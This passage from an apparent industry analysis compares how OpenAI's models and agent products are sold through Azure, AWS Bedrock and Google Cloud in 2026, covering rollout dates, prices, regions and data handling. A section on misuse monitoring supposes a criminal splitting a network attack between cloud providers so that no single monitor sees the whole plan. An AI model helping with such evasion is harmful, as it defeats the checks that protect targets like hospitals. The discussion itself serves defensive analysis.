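3. The agent uses an email tool to ask the policyholder for a repair estimate. The runtime records that the email went out and that the claim is waiting for a reply. If a server crashes on Tuesday, the agent won't send the email again when it restarts.
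4. The agent lists the damage in a spreadsheet on a computer set aside for its work, and the runtime keeps the file.
5. On Thursday, the estimate arrives. The runtime loads the history, the tool records and the file, and the agent carries on with the same identity and permissions.
6. On Friday, the agent proposes a payment of $2,400. This is above its limit, so the runtime holds the payment until a claims manager approves it.

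Without such a runtime, the insurer's developers would also have to write the software that handles errors and resumes interrupted work.

Sending the stored history to the model at every step could get expensive. Since July, Bedrock has offered a 90% discount on cached input, which is text it has kept from an earlier request. At a hypothetical price of $2 per million tokens, sending the same 20,000-token history fifty times would cost $2 without caching, or about 24 cents if every request after the first gets the discount.

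A stateful runtime can also make it harder to leave a cloud provider. An insurer that sends stateless requests can switch providers by redirecting the requests and testing the new service. If it has 5,000 half-finished claims in a stateful runtime, it also has to move their histories, files and permissions. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* noted that the difficulty depends on what the runtime stores and whether another provider can read it. Holger Mueller, an analyst quoted in Constellation Research's *Amazon, OpenAI forge multi-faceted partnership*, expected the runtime to create "substantial stickiness for AWS".

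### From the runtime to Bedrock Managed Agents

OpenAI and AWS announced Bedrock Managed Agents on 28 April, two months after they promised the runtime. It has three main parts. OpenAI's models do the reasoning. The Codex harness, the software around the model in Codex, manages context and directs long tasks. Amazon's AgentCore provides the computers agents work on and tools for running code, using the web and connecting to other software, as SiliconANGLE's *AWS brings OpenAI's AI models and Codex programming assistant to its cloud* (2026) explained.

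Managed Agents is most likely the February runtime under a new name, or a product built around it. The companies developed both jointly for Bedrock, connected both to AgentCore and promised the same main features for both. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI (Preview)* calls the product a "managed runtime". But the April announcements don't explicitly identify it as the runtime promised in February.

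The biggest difference is that Managed Agents keeps both the runtime and the inference inside AWS, while the February plan was for model calls to run on Azure. An insurer whose rules require claims data to stay on AWS could hardly have used a runtime that sent each claim to Azure.

The underlying technology is not exclusive to Amazon. On 10 September, OpenAI began directly selling agents built on the same harness, through a service it manages itself (*Introducing the Agents API*, 2026). Managed Agents is a better fit for companies already on AWS, because each agent gets an AWS identity and companies can control the agent with the permissions they already use for other software.

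### The rollout on Bedrock

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI products on Bedrock | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 28 April | Models including GPT-5.5, Codex, Managed Agents | Limited preview |
| 1 June | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, Codex | General availability |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | General availability |
| 11 August | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and GPT-5.6 Sol for cyber defence | Eligible customers only |
| 8 September | GPT-6 Astra | General availability |
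| By 1 December | Managed Agents | Public preview |

OpenAI's models and Codex reached general availability first, just under five weeks after the limited preview, according to Vaughan (2026) in *Codex on Amazon Bedrock Goes GA*. Managed Agents, the product that had caused the dispute with Microsoft, has taken much longer. AWS still described it as "coming soon" in a June post, which the HKU SPACE AI Hub's *OpenAI models and Codex on Amazon Bedrock are now generally available* reproduced. It had reached public preview by 1 December, as OpenAI (2026) announced at AWS's annual conference, but it was still not generally available nine months after the agreement.

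From June, customers paid for Codex by the token and did not need a licence for each developer. An insurer, for example, could let 200 developers try it and pay only for the tokens they used.

The GPT-5.6 family came in three versions: Sol for difficult reasoning, Terra for everyday work at half the cost of GPT-5.5, and Luna for large volumes of simple tasks. AWS charged the same prices as OpenAI, so any cut AWS took had to come out of what OpenAI received. AWS also counted purchases towards customers' committed spend.

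The cybersecurity models, which OpenAI offers under the name Daybreak, came with more restrictions. Customers have to enrol through OpenAI or AWS, and only eligible ones can use them. In August, Daybreak Red gave access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI had trained specially for security work, and Daybreak Blue gave access to GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards adjusted for defenders. A model that helps a bank find weaknesses in its own systems could also help a criminal break into someone else's.

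In December, OpenAI added newer cyber models and offered up to $25 million in AWS credits to customers in essential services. Each eligible customer can receive $50,000, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI and AWS Expand Partnership With Cyber Models on Bedrock* (2026), so the full $25 million would cover 500 customers.

### Custom models for Amazon's own products

Amazon is also a customer of OpenAI under the agreement. The companies said they would develop customised models that Amazon's teams could adapt for products and agents that the public uses directly. These would be available alongside Nova, Amazon's own family of models.

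Tom's Hardware reported that the products would include Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Neither the companies' announcement nor the equity letter names Alexa or any other product. Amazon's log doesn't list a custom model, but it covers products for Bedrock customers, so a model for Amazon's internal use might not appear there.

The public terms do not oblige Amazon to use OpenAI's models in its products. It can also use its own Nova models or Anthropic's. Amazon has promised to invest up to $33 billion in Anthropic and had invested $18 billion by the end of July.

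## The Google Cloud agreement and its preview

From what the companies have made public, OpenAI's agreement with Google is much simpler than its agreement with Amazon. Google will sell OpenAI's models and let customers use Codex with them. The announcement of 21 October 2026 includes no purchase of shares, no joint product like Managed Agents and no right to sell Frontier. Selected customers could start testing three models that day, but most of what the companies promised was still to come.

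News reports did not clearly distinguish the private preview from general availability. Schoon (2026), in *OpenAI GPT models are coming to Google Antigravity 'soon'*, wrote that the models would come to Google Cloud "in the coming weeks", referring to general availability. Rockweew (2026), in *Google Cloud integra OpenAI, Gemini e Claude*, a short article on a Brazilian technology site, wrote that Google had already put them live, referring to the private preview.

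### What customers could use on the first day

The preview opened with GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Google recommends Astra for demanding coding, research and computer use (operating programs on a screen as a person would). It describes Sol as nearly as intelligent as Astra at a lower cost, and Luna as a fast, cheap model for everyday work. Digital Matters explained that Google got the older Astra with the newer Sol because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-6.1 Astra.

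An insurer might use all three. Luna could sort incoming claims by type, Sol could summarise them, and Astra could work through the few disputed ones that come with hundreds of pages of documents.

Companies request access to the preview through a form. Once approved, they can use Google's APIs to build applications for internal testing but not for production, according to EconoTimes, and their developers can use Codex with the same models.

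The ban on production use probably matters less for Codex than for the models themselves. If the insurer's claims program sends live claims to GPT-6 Astra, the preview model is part of a production system. But when a developer uses Codex to fix a bug in that program, only the corrected code goes into production. A company would still want to check this interpretation with Google.

Google had limited early access to a rival's model before. In April, Gerstenhaber (2026) announced in *Claude Mythos Preview* that a select group of customers could use Anthropic's newest and most powerful model in a private preview. A limited start is therefore not a sign that Google was reluctant about OpenAI in particular.

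### What the companies promised

| Item | Status on 21 October 2026 | Date given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three OpenAI models for testing | Open to selected customers | Available that day |
| Codex with models hosted by Google | Open to selected customers | Available that day |
| General availability, including production use | Promised | "In the coming weeks" |
| Zero data retention | Promised | "Coming soon" |
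| Confidential Compute | Promised | "Coming soon" |
| OpenAI's models in Google Antigravity | Promised | "Soon" |
| OpenAI's models in Google's Gemini products for business | Promised | "Soon" |

Zero data retention means that the provider deletes a customer's requests and the model's answers after processing them. Without it, a provider may keep them temporarily, for example to check for misuse. Providers routinely encrypt data in storage and in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt data to process it. During processing, Confidential Compute keeps the data in a protected part of the machine that even the machine's operators should be unable to read.

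Both features matter most to companies in regulated industries, which OpenAI is trying to attract. Its announcement devotes a paragraph to their need to control who can see sensitive data. A health insurer, for example, handles claims that contain diagnoses. During the preview, it can't use the models on live claims and doesn't yet have the two protections its lawyers are most likely to ask about. It does get Google's promise that requests and answers will stay within boundaries it sets and that nobody will train foundation models on them.

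Antigravity, Google's environment for writing software with AI agents, competes with OpenAI's Codex. A developer would then be able to use Codex with a model hosted by Google, or Antigravity with a model made by OpenAI. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 were already available in Antigravity to eligible Google Cloud customers when OpenAI's deal became public, according to GadgetBond's *Google Antigravity adds Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5* (2026).

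The companies describe the last promise differently. Google says the models will come to "Gemini for business", while OpenAI names the Gemini Agent. These may be the same thing, or OpenAI may be naming one product within a larger group. Either way, office workers who never open a model catalogue would be able to use OpenAI's models.

Box, which stores and manages documents for other businesses, supported the launch with a statement from Yashodha Bhavnani, its vice-president for AI products. She said that Box "will be able to" give its customers access to OpenAI's models through Google Cloud, Pogorelec reported. Google's buyers might therefore include software makers like Box, which build models into products they sell, as well as companies like the insurer, which use models for their own work. Software makers need production use even more than the insurer does, because they can't charge customers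 for an internal test.

### The position in early December

On 23 November, Google's release notes did not yet list the GPT-6 models as generally available. The models were most likely still not generally available in early December 2026, since no news report of a general release had appeared.

The delay isn't long yet. OpenAI's models took 34 days to go from limited preview to general availability on AWS. Google's preview had been running for 33 days on 23 November and 45 days by 5 December. Google says its previews last six months on average. If this one does too, the models will become generally available in late April 2027, later than "the coming weeks" suggests.

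The preview models are no longer OpenAI's newest. On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol simultaneously in Codex, its API and ChatGPT Work, its version of ChatGPT for professional tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the company's new model for the hardest projects and Sol as its model for everyday work. Neither seems to have reached Google Cloud by early December.

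The difference is large enough to affect the results of a customer's test. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). An insurer that spent November trying GPT-6 Astra on old claims might conclude that the model is too expensive, even though its successor would have been affordable. If Google moves to the newer models at general availability, which seems likely, the insurer will have to repeat at least part of its test.

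Neither Google nor OpenAI published prices for the preview. The nearest guide is what OpenAI charges customers who buy from it directly, although those prices are for the newer models:

| Model, bought from OpenAI | Per million tokens read | Per million tokens written | 100,000 claims a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | $3,600 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | $900 |

The last column assumes that each claim has 3,000 tokens and each summary 300. AWS matched OpenAI's prices for the GPT-5.6 models, and Google may well do the same. If Google charged noticeably more, customers without a spending commitment to use up would have a good reason to buy from OpenAI.

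The companies also haven't said which regions Google will run the models in. For example, a German insurer that must keep its customers' data in the European Union can't tell whether it could use the models even after general availability.

### Buying through Google

Reports mostly describe purchases through Google's Marketplace in the future tense, and it isn't clear whether preview customers already pay this way, or pay at all.

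According to Pogorelec, OpenAI's models qualify for both a customer's overall committed spend with Google Cloud and a Flexible Savings Plan, which covers only AI models. The same purchase apparently counts towards both commitments.

Suppose the insurer signs up for a savings plan of $50,000 a month. In January it spends the full amount on Gemini. In February it finds that GPT-6.1 Sol writes better summaries, so it spends $30,000 on Sol and $20,000 on Gemini. It gets the lower prices in both months, and all $100,000 counts towards the much larger sum it has promised to spend with Google over three years. In March it has few claims and uses only $35,000 worth of models. It would presumably still owe the full $50,000, so it is safer for a customer to commit to an amount close to its lowest monthly spending.

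Spending on Claude also counts towards a customer's Google Cloud commitment, even when Anthropic runs the service itself. The purchase route removes a disadvantage OpenAI had against Claude and Gemini on Google Cloud, but it doesn't give OpenAI an advantage over them.

Cloud providers often give free credits to start-ups and charities, but Digital Matters found nothing from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic on whether customers can use promotional or nonprofit credits for these models.

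### What neither company disclosed

Besides prices and regions, OpenAI and Google left out most of the terms between themselves:

- how they divide the revenue from sales
- how long the contract lasts
- whether either company has any exclusive right
- whether the deal is tied to an investment or to a purchase of computing.

How Google and OpenAI divide the revenue is hard to guess, because it depends on who pays for the computers that run the models. Google might pay for them and keep a large part of each sale to cover the cost. Or OpenAI might rent them from Google, which would then need only a small fee for making the sale.

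Suppose a customer pays $100, the computing costs $40, and Microsoft's revenue share is 20% of what OpenAI receives, before OpenAI deducts its costs.

| | Google pays for the computing | OpenAI pays for the computing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google keeps from the sale | $50 | $10 |
| OpenAI receives | $50 | $90 |
| OpenAI pays Google for computing | $0 | $40 |
| OpenAI pays Microsoft | $10 | $18 |
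| OpenAI has left | $40 | $32 |

These figures are hypothetical. Google ends up with $10 after the cost of computing under either arrangement. If OpenAI pays for the computing itself, it reports almost twice as much revenue but owes Microsoft $8 more. A company preparing to list its shares might like the higher revenue figure, but its finance department might prefer to keep the $8. Once OpenAI's payments to Microsoft reach their cap, OpenAI keeps the same amount under both arrangements.

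The length of OpenAI's contract with Google also matters to customers. Suppose the insurer signs a three-year commitment with Google partly because it wants OpenAI's models. If OpenAI's contract ends after two years, the insurer still owes the third year's money and has to spend it on something else. Google sells plenty of other models, so the money wouldn't be wasted, but the insurer would have to rebuild and retest its claims program.

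Google claims to be the only large cloud provider that offers Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models together. AWS already sold Claude and OpenAI's models and lacked only Gemini, which belongs to Google, so the claim doesn't suggest that OpenAI gave Google an exclusive right. The only public exclusive right is Amazon's right to distribute Frontier, which limits what Google can sell.

An investment or a large new purchase of computing is the least likely of the undisclosed terms. Companies usually announce such deals, as OpenAI and Amazon did in February, and shareholders of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would expect to hear of a multibillion-dollar stake in its best-known AI rival. The companies could easily have agreed on a smaller purchase of capacity, enough to serve the customers Google brings in, without announcing it. OpenAI was already buying computing from Google under their 2025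 agreement.

### Why Google sells a rival's models

Google makes Gemini, so any request that its customers send to GPT-6 Astra might otherwise have gone to Gemini. But Mike Leone, an analyst at the research firm Moor Insights & Strategy, told Fried that he didn't think Google was necessarily hurting Gemini, because customers pay for Google's cloud platform, data services and security whichever model they choose.

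For example, suppose the insurer spends $1 million a year on models, and Google keeps 20% when the model comes from OpenAI. The insurer also spends another $2 million a year to store its claims and run its claims program on Google Cloud.

If Google doesn't have OpenAI's models and the insurer insists on them, the insurer might move its claims work to AWS, and Google would lose the $2 million. By selling the models, Google keeps that and earns another $200,000, so it is $2.2 million better off. Another insurer of the same size might have been content with Gemini but switch to OpenAI because the models are now in the same catalogue. Google would then get $200,000 from this customer instead of $1 million, a loss of $800,000. The gain from keeping one customer like the first would offset the loss from almost three like the second.

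However, a company can keep its claims on Google Cloud and buy OpenAI's models directly from OpenAI over the internet, as many presumably did before October. Google gains only $200,000 when such a customer buys the models through Google instead, and it needs four of these customers to make up for one that switches from Gemini. These figures are revenues, and the profits could look different because Google also has to pay for running Gemini. The deal therefore makes most sense for Google if a fair number of customers would otherwise have moved their data elsewhere. Leone said that many Google Cloud customers want OpenAI's models without moving their data, which shows there is demand but not how many customers would have left.

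Google had decided to sell other companies' models long before October. It was already selling Claude, and when it added Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026, Gerstenhaber (2026) said Google was committed to offering customers "the leading selection of models". According to Hu, Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, has told Reuters that his platform is open and welcomes any model that developers like. In the October announcement, he added that choosing the right model for each job would help customers lower their costs. After years of saying this, Google would have found it awkward to leave out OpenAI once Microsoft's exclusivity no longer prevented a deal.

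OpenAI is still a harder case for Google than Anthropic. Google has invested in Anthropic, so it benefits as an owner when Claude sells well. It has no announced stake in OpenAI, which competes with it in search as well as in AI models. If OpenAI uses its income from Google's customers to improve ChatGPT, that may hurt Google's search business, which matters far more to Google than a cut of model sales.

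Google also has to supply the computing capacity. Rockweew argued that any capacity Google uses to serve OpenAI's models strengthens the Gemini team's biggest rival, and linked this conflict to the departure of Noam Shazeer, a Gemini co-leader who left for OpenAI. The article gives no evidence that this was why he left. The general point is sound if Google is short of chips, because a chip serving GPT-6 Astra can't train or run Gemini at the same time. The conflict is much smaller if Google has spare chips or can buy more with revenue from these sales.

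The most direct risk is to Gemini's sales. Until October, Google Cloud customers that preferred OpenAI's models had to get them from a separate supplier, and some must have chosen Gemini because it was less trouble. They will no longer have that reason once OpenAI's models leave the preview. Leone told Fried that Gemini would have to compete for such customers with OpenAI's models in the same catalogue, although he read the deal as a sign of Google's confidence. The shared catalogue also makes it easier to switch from OpenAI's models to Gemini. A company that has used only OpenAI's models can try Gemini on the same claims, under the same savings plan, by changing little more than the model name in its requests.

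## The three arrangements side by side

In early December 2026, companies could run their businesses on OpenAI's models through Azure and AWS, but could only test them on Google Cloud.

| | Azure | AWS | Google Cloud |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release status | General availability | General availability | Private preview |
| Exclusive rights | None since April 2026, but OpenAI's products ship first on Azure | Only outside cloud provider that may sell Frontier | Not disclosed |
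| Linked investment | Microsoft owns about 25% of OpenAI | Amazon invested $50 billion and owns about 5% | Not disclosed |
| Newest OpenAI models | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra, and cyber models for eligible customers | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna |
| Agent products | Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service; Azure also hosts Frontier | Codex, Managed Agents (public preview), right to sell Frontier | Codex (private preview) |
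| Price of GPT-6 Astra per million tokens | $10 read, $50 written | $10 read, $50 written | Not disclosed |
| Committed spend | Presumably counts, as for other Azure services | Counts | Counts |

OpenAI's models are "available on all three clouds" in the sense that some customers of each provider can send them requests. An insurer choosing a provider would probably take the phrase to mean that all three offer the same model at the same time and price, with the same functions and protections. GPT-6 Astra is a good model for checking this because all three providers offer it and two have published detailed terms for it.

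### When GPT-6 Astra arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, at first only to selected customers in its Daybreak cybersecurity programme, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI promised to extend access within days to paying ChatGPT users and customers of its own API, Azure and Bedrock.

Microsoft opened the model on Foundry the same day, but only through its Limited Access Program. It said that more participating customers would get access "over the coming days". futurework.blog's *GPT-6 Astra in Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reports that the model did not appear in a Foundry account checked on 4 September.

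Microsoft most likely lifted the restriction on 4 September, making the model generally available on Azure. It doesn't seem to have announced the change separately, but it edited its launch post. The version updated that afternoon, Seattle time (Sweetman and Moneypenny, *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026), has "now generally available" in its web address and a main picture whose file name ends in "nowga_allcustomers". A file name is weak evidence, but Microsoft is unlikely to have put that picture on a post about limited access. By 14 September, the post stated that all customers could use the model (Microsoft, *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

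| Step | Date in 2026 | Days after OpenAI's release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limited access on Azure | 3 September | 0 |
| General availability on Azure | 4 September (most likely) | 1 |
| General availability on Bedrock | 8 September | 5 |
| Private preview on Google Cloud | 21 October | 48 |
| General availability on Google Cloud | Most likely not by 5 December | More than 93 |

Azure customers could use GPT-6 Astra in production from Friday 4 September, four days before AWS customers. The following Monday was Labor Day, a US public holiday, so AWS was only one working day behind.

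### How much of a lead Microsoft gets

OpenAI's other releases gave Microsoft even less of a lead. The GPT-5.6 models became generally available on both Azure and Bedrock on 9 July.

Microsoft made GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol generally available on Azure on 17 November, the day OpenAI released them (Microsoft, 2026). The best evidence for Bedrock is ModelIndex.ai's price comparison, *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026), which already listed Astra on Bedrock that evening, US time. The listing included an uptime figure, which suggests that the service was running, so any lead Azure had was probably a matter of hours. The comparison had no offer from Google. Its "8 providers" are eight offers from three companies: OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon.

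These releases are compatible with the first-ship term only if a tie or a lead of a few hours counts as "first". The April announcement didn't settle whether Azure has to come before OpenAI's own app. Apparently it doesn't, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in its own products and on Azure on the same day. The releases don't show whether a preview counts as having "shipped", because Azure was ahead of AWS with both limited access and general availability of GPT-6 Astra.

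The term may not have caused the four-day gap in September. AWS may have needed longer to prepare, or preferred not to launch over a holiday weekend. Even if it did, very few companies would choose a cloud provider for a lead this short, so the term seems worth little to Microsoft for ordinary model releases. It could be worth more for a product like Managed Agents, which takes months to build into a provider's systems.

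Google's 48-day delay has a different cause. Until October, Google had no announced agreement to sell OpenAI's frontier models. GPT-6.2 is the better test of how quickly Google gets new models now that it has an agreement, and there was still no sign of it on Google Cloud 18 days after its release.

### Is it the same model?

GPT-6 Astra appears to be the same model on Bedrock as in OpenAI's own API. In both places it has a context window of about 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 128,000 can be output, according to AWS's Bedrock documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* and AI2SQL's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*.

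The model's answers may still differ a little between providers, because each adds its own controls, such as Microsoft's content filtering, and runs the model on its own mix of chips. Microsoft has been adding its own Maia 200 chips to Azure alongside Nvidia's and AMD's, according to StorageReview's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra Hits GA in Microsoft Foundry*. An insurer that has approved the model on one cloud should repeat at least some of its tests before moving to another.

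The choice of models differs more. Azure customers could use GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna from 22 September, when *GPT-6 Astra, Sol, and Luna for production AI agents in Microsoft Foundry* (Moneypenny, 2026) presented the three together. On 26 October, Microsoft (2026) added GPT-6.1 Terra, which it recommends for agents that read charts and scanned documents or operate desktop programs. An insurer that receives many paper claims might want Terra, but it wasn't among the three models that Google had begun testing five days earlier.

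AWS says it will not retire GPT-6 Astra before 8 September 2027. OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra within weeks, so a promise of a full year is useful to a company that has spent months testing a model.

### Prices

OpenAI, Microsoft and AWS all launched GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Microsoft and AWS charge this price if the customer lets them process requests anywhere in the world, and 10% more if processing must stay in the United States. OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20% lower, at $8 and $40, and ModelIndex.ai listed the same reduction on Azure and Bedrock.

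The insurer's 100,000 claims a month, with 3,000 tokens read and 300 written for each, would cost:

| Where the insurer buys the model | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's own API | $4,500 | $3,600 |
| Azure or Bedrock, processed anywhere | $4,500 | $3,600 |
| Azure or Bedrock, processed in the US | $4,950 | $3,960 |
| Azure, processed in the EU | Not offered at launch | $4,320 |
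| Google Cloud | Not disclosed | Not offered |

These are list prices, so they don't reflect negotiated discounts or committed spend.

Microsoft and AWS also charge the same for long requests. When a request to GPT-6 Astra exceeds 272,000 input tokens, the price per input token doubles and the price per output token rises by half. If the insurer sends a disputed claim with 270,000 tokens of documents and gets a 2,000-token answer, it pays $2.80. With 280,000 tokens of documents, it pays $5.75, so removing enough duplicate pages to stay under the threshold could roughly halve the bill.

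Caching costs the same on both clouds too. Cached text is again 90% cheaper to read, but storing it costs $12.50 per million tokens, 25% more than reading it without caching. Suppose every request begins with the same 20,000-token claims manual. Without caching, the manual adds 20 cents to each request. With caching, it adds 25 cents to the first request and 2 cents to each later request while the text remains stored, so caching costs less overall by the second request.

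### Speed and guaranteed capacity

The three sellers differ more in the levels of service they offer. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI has a fast mode at twice the standard price and an "Ultrafast" mode at three times, rising to six times in March 2027. It also charges less for work that can wait, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026). Customers save 30% if they give OpenAI up to two hours to answer, 40% if they give it eight hours, and 50% if they use batch processing. If the insurer needed its summaries only by the next morning, it could use batch processing and pay OpenAI $1,800 a month instead of $3,600.

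AWS sells GPT-6 Astra only at its Standard tier, where customers pay for what they use. It doesn't offer the model at the Priority, Flex or Reserved tiers, which Bedrock has for some other models. Microsoft started with pay-as-you-go alone, but by 14 September it had added Provisioned Throughput, which gives a customer dedicated capacity and a guaranteed processing rate. An insurer that expects thousands of claims in the hours after a storm might choose Azure for this reason.

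On Bedrock, such an insurer would also have to watch its quota, the number of tokens it may use per minute. On the main Bedrock service, each token that GPT-6 Astra writes counts as ten toward the quota. A 3,000-token claim with a 300-token summary therefore uses 6,000 tokens, half of them for the summary.

### Regions

The model may process a request in a different region from the one where the customer sends it, so a list of supported regions can be misleading. AWS accepts requests for GPT-6 Astra in 17 regions, including Frankfurt, Paris, Ireland, London and Stockholm. For these five, it offers only "global" routing, which means it may process the request anywhere in the world. AWS recommends global routing only for customers with no rules about where their data must stay.

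| Where the processing has to stay | GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock | GPT-6 Astra on Azure, September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One particular region | Oregon only | Not offered |
| The United States | Yes | Yes |
| The European Union | No | Not offered |
| No restriction | Yes | Yes |

A German insurer that has to keep its claims data in the EU therefore couldn't use GPT-6 Astra through AWS, even though Frankfurt is on the list. It couldn't use the model on Azure either, because Microsoft offered only global and US processing.

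In July, Microsoft announced a wider choice of processing locations for the older GPT-5.6 models, including a zone that keeps processing within Asia-Pacific. GPT-6.2 Astra may have solved the German insurer's problem, since ModelIndex.ai lists an EU price for it on Azure, 20% above the global price. The site lists no EU option for it on Bedrock. Google and OpenAI haven't said which regions Google will use.

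### Functions

Moving a program between OpenAI's API and Bedrock takes little work. Bedrock accepts the two main formats for requests to OpenAI's models, Chat Completions and the newer Responses API. A developer can keep using OpenAI's software library and change the web address, the access key and the model's name. Bedrock's main service also accepts Converse, AWS's common format for models from different makers, which makes it easier to replace an OpenAI model with, say, Claude.

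The choice of format affects what the model can do. In OpenAI's own API, GPT-6.2 Astra can call tools (other software, such as a claims database) only through the Responses API, according to TrustList. OpenAI is also testing a feature there that lets the model hand parts of a job to other agents. New functions like this may well reach the cloud providers' customers later than OpenAI's direct customers, because each provider has to build support for them into its own service.

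AWS customers can also set ChatGPT Work to use GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock, so office staff can use the model through an OpenAI app while AWS does the processing. Google and OpenAI have announced a similar connection only for Codex.

### Who can see the data

AWS gives the clearest account of how it handles prompts and answers. According to its launch post, reproduced in HKU SPACE's *Take on your most ambitious work with GPT-6 Astra on Amazon Bedrock*, AWS runs the model on Bedrock's own inference system, and its chips prevent even AWS staff from reading prompts and answers during processing. AWS doesn't use the data for training, and customers don't have to agree to share it with OpenAI. OpenAI presumably still learns how much AWS sells, since it has to be paid, but it doesn't need customers' prompts or answers for that.

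When AWS's automated checks flag a request as possible misuse, AWS stores the traffic for up to 30 days and examines it with software. Customers can ask for zero data retention through their AWS account team.

| | Azure | AWS | Google Cloud |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who runs the servers | Microsoft | AWS | Not disclosed |
| Can the provider's staff read prompts? | Not stated at launch | Not during processing | Not disclosed |
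| Retention | Not stated at launch | Flagged traffic for up to 30 days, or none on request | Zero retention promised |
| Does data go to OpenAI? | Not stated at launch | Sharing not required | Not disclosed |
| Used to train models | No | No | No |

"Not stated at launch" means that Microsoft didn't cover the point when it announced GPT-6 Astra. An Azure customer would have to check Azure's general terms. In the launch post, Microsoft promised encryption and warned that customers remain responsible for choosing the right settings.

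The insurer could also buy from OpenAI directly, in which case OpenAI processes the claims itself. OpenAI offers zero data retention for GPT-6 Astra to eligible API customers, but they have to apply, and it covers only some services. A company that doesn't want OpenAI to receive its data at all therefore has a good reason to buy through AWS, even at the same price.

### Who watches for misuse

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach "Critical" for cybersecurity under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its system for rating dangerous abilities and deciding which safeguards they require. OpenAI can monitor such a model for misuse itself when it sells the model directly, but much of that monitoring has to happen inside AWS when AWS sells the model and promises customers that they needn't share their data with OpenAI.

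Suppose a criminal opens an AWS account in the name of a software company and asks GPT-6 Astra to break into a hospital's network. Several safeguards could stop the attack:

1. OpenAI has trained the model to respect security boundaries and to resist attempts to get around its safeguards. This training is part of the model, so it should work on any cloud.
2. Automated safeguards monitor the activity in real time and can pause or stop it. On AWS, they run inside Bedrock, so they don't have to send the requests to OpenAI.
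3. AWS stores the flagged traffic for up to 30 days, and its software can look for a pattern across several requests.

AWS doesn't say in its launch post what happens next, such as who decides to close the account or whether AWS tells OpenAI. This could matter if the criminal splits the attack between providers, perhaps looking for weaknesses through Bedrock and writing the attack code through Azure. Each provider might see only half of the plan, which might not look alarming on its own. OpenAI would be the natural company to put the halves together, but it may not receive either. The companies may well have a private arrangement for sharing warnings.

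Zero data retention involves a similar trade-off. A bank has good reasons to ask for it, but if an employee misuses the model, AWS has no stored traffic to examine afterwards. The real-time safeguards should still work, since they don't need stored data, but they have to detect the misuse as it happens.

For the most dangerous models, OpenAI and AWS rely more on checking who the customer is. Amazon says it designed the first Daybreak models on Bedrock so that nobody can see customers' prompts or answers, which makes it especially important to keep criminals from getting access. In December, eligible AWS customers gained access to GPT-6 Cyber through Daybreak Red, and to GPT-6 Sol and Luna through Daybreak Blue. Newsroom America reports that JPMorgan Chase is using OpenAI's cyber models on Bedrock to run practice attacks on its own systems.

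These restricted programmes also help legitimate security teams that the ordinary safeguards would delay. GPT-6.2 came with stricter cyber safeguards, which OpenAI says may hinder some vulnerability research (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates*, 2026). A security firm that finds the ordinary model too cautious could apply for Daybreak instead. GPT-6.2 Cyber, the specialised version, was still "coming soon" to Bedrock at the start of December.

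Microsoft's Limited Access Program also restricted who could use GPT-6 Astra, but most likely for only about a day. Since then, Azure has relied on content filtering, monitoring and the controls that customers set for their own agents, such as requiring a person to approve important actions. On Google Cloud, the invitation-only preview keeps most potential attackers out for now, but Google and OpenAI will need a more lasting arrangement before general availability. They haven't said who runs the servers, so it is unclear which of them will watch for misuse.

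## Whether selling through every cloud brings OpenAI more business customers

By selling through other companies' clouds, OpenAI hopes to reach businesses that would not otherwise have bought from it. Denise Dresser, its chief revenue officer, made this argument in a memo to staff on 12 April 2026, first reported by CNBC. She wrote that the partnership with Microsoft had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are", which for many meant Amazon Bedrock. GPT-6 Astra costs the same from AWS as from OpenAI, so OpenAI isn't using low prices to win customers on other companies' clouds.

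The full argument has four premises:

1. Many companies buy AI only through a cloud provider they already use.
2. OpenAI could not reach these companies while Azure was the only cloud provider selling its models.
3. Sales through AWS and Google Cloud are additional, and do not just replace purchases that customers used to make from OpenAI directly.
4. OpenAI still makes a profit on these sales after the provider takes its cut.

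OpenAI gains customers if it is right about how companies buy and about what it lost by selling only through Azure. Whether it also makes more money depends on the other two premises.

### How companies buy models

The best evidence on buying habits comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned stock market listing. Shortly before Anthropic made the filing public, Hu reported that 47% of the company's 2025 revenue came through Amazon's and Google's clouds. *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the share for two other periods, and *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives the revenue totals.

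| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Share through clouds | Sales through clouds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $41 million | 11% | About $4.5 million |
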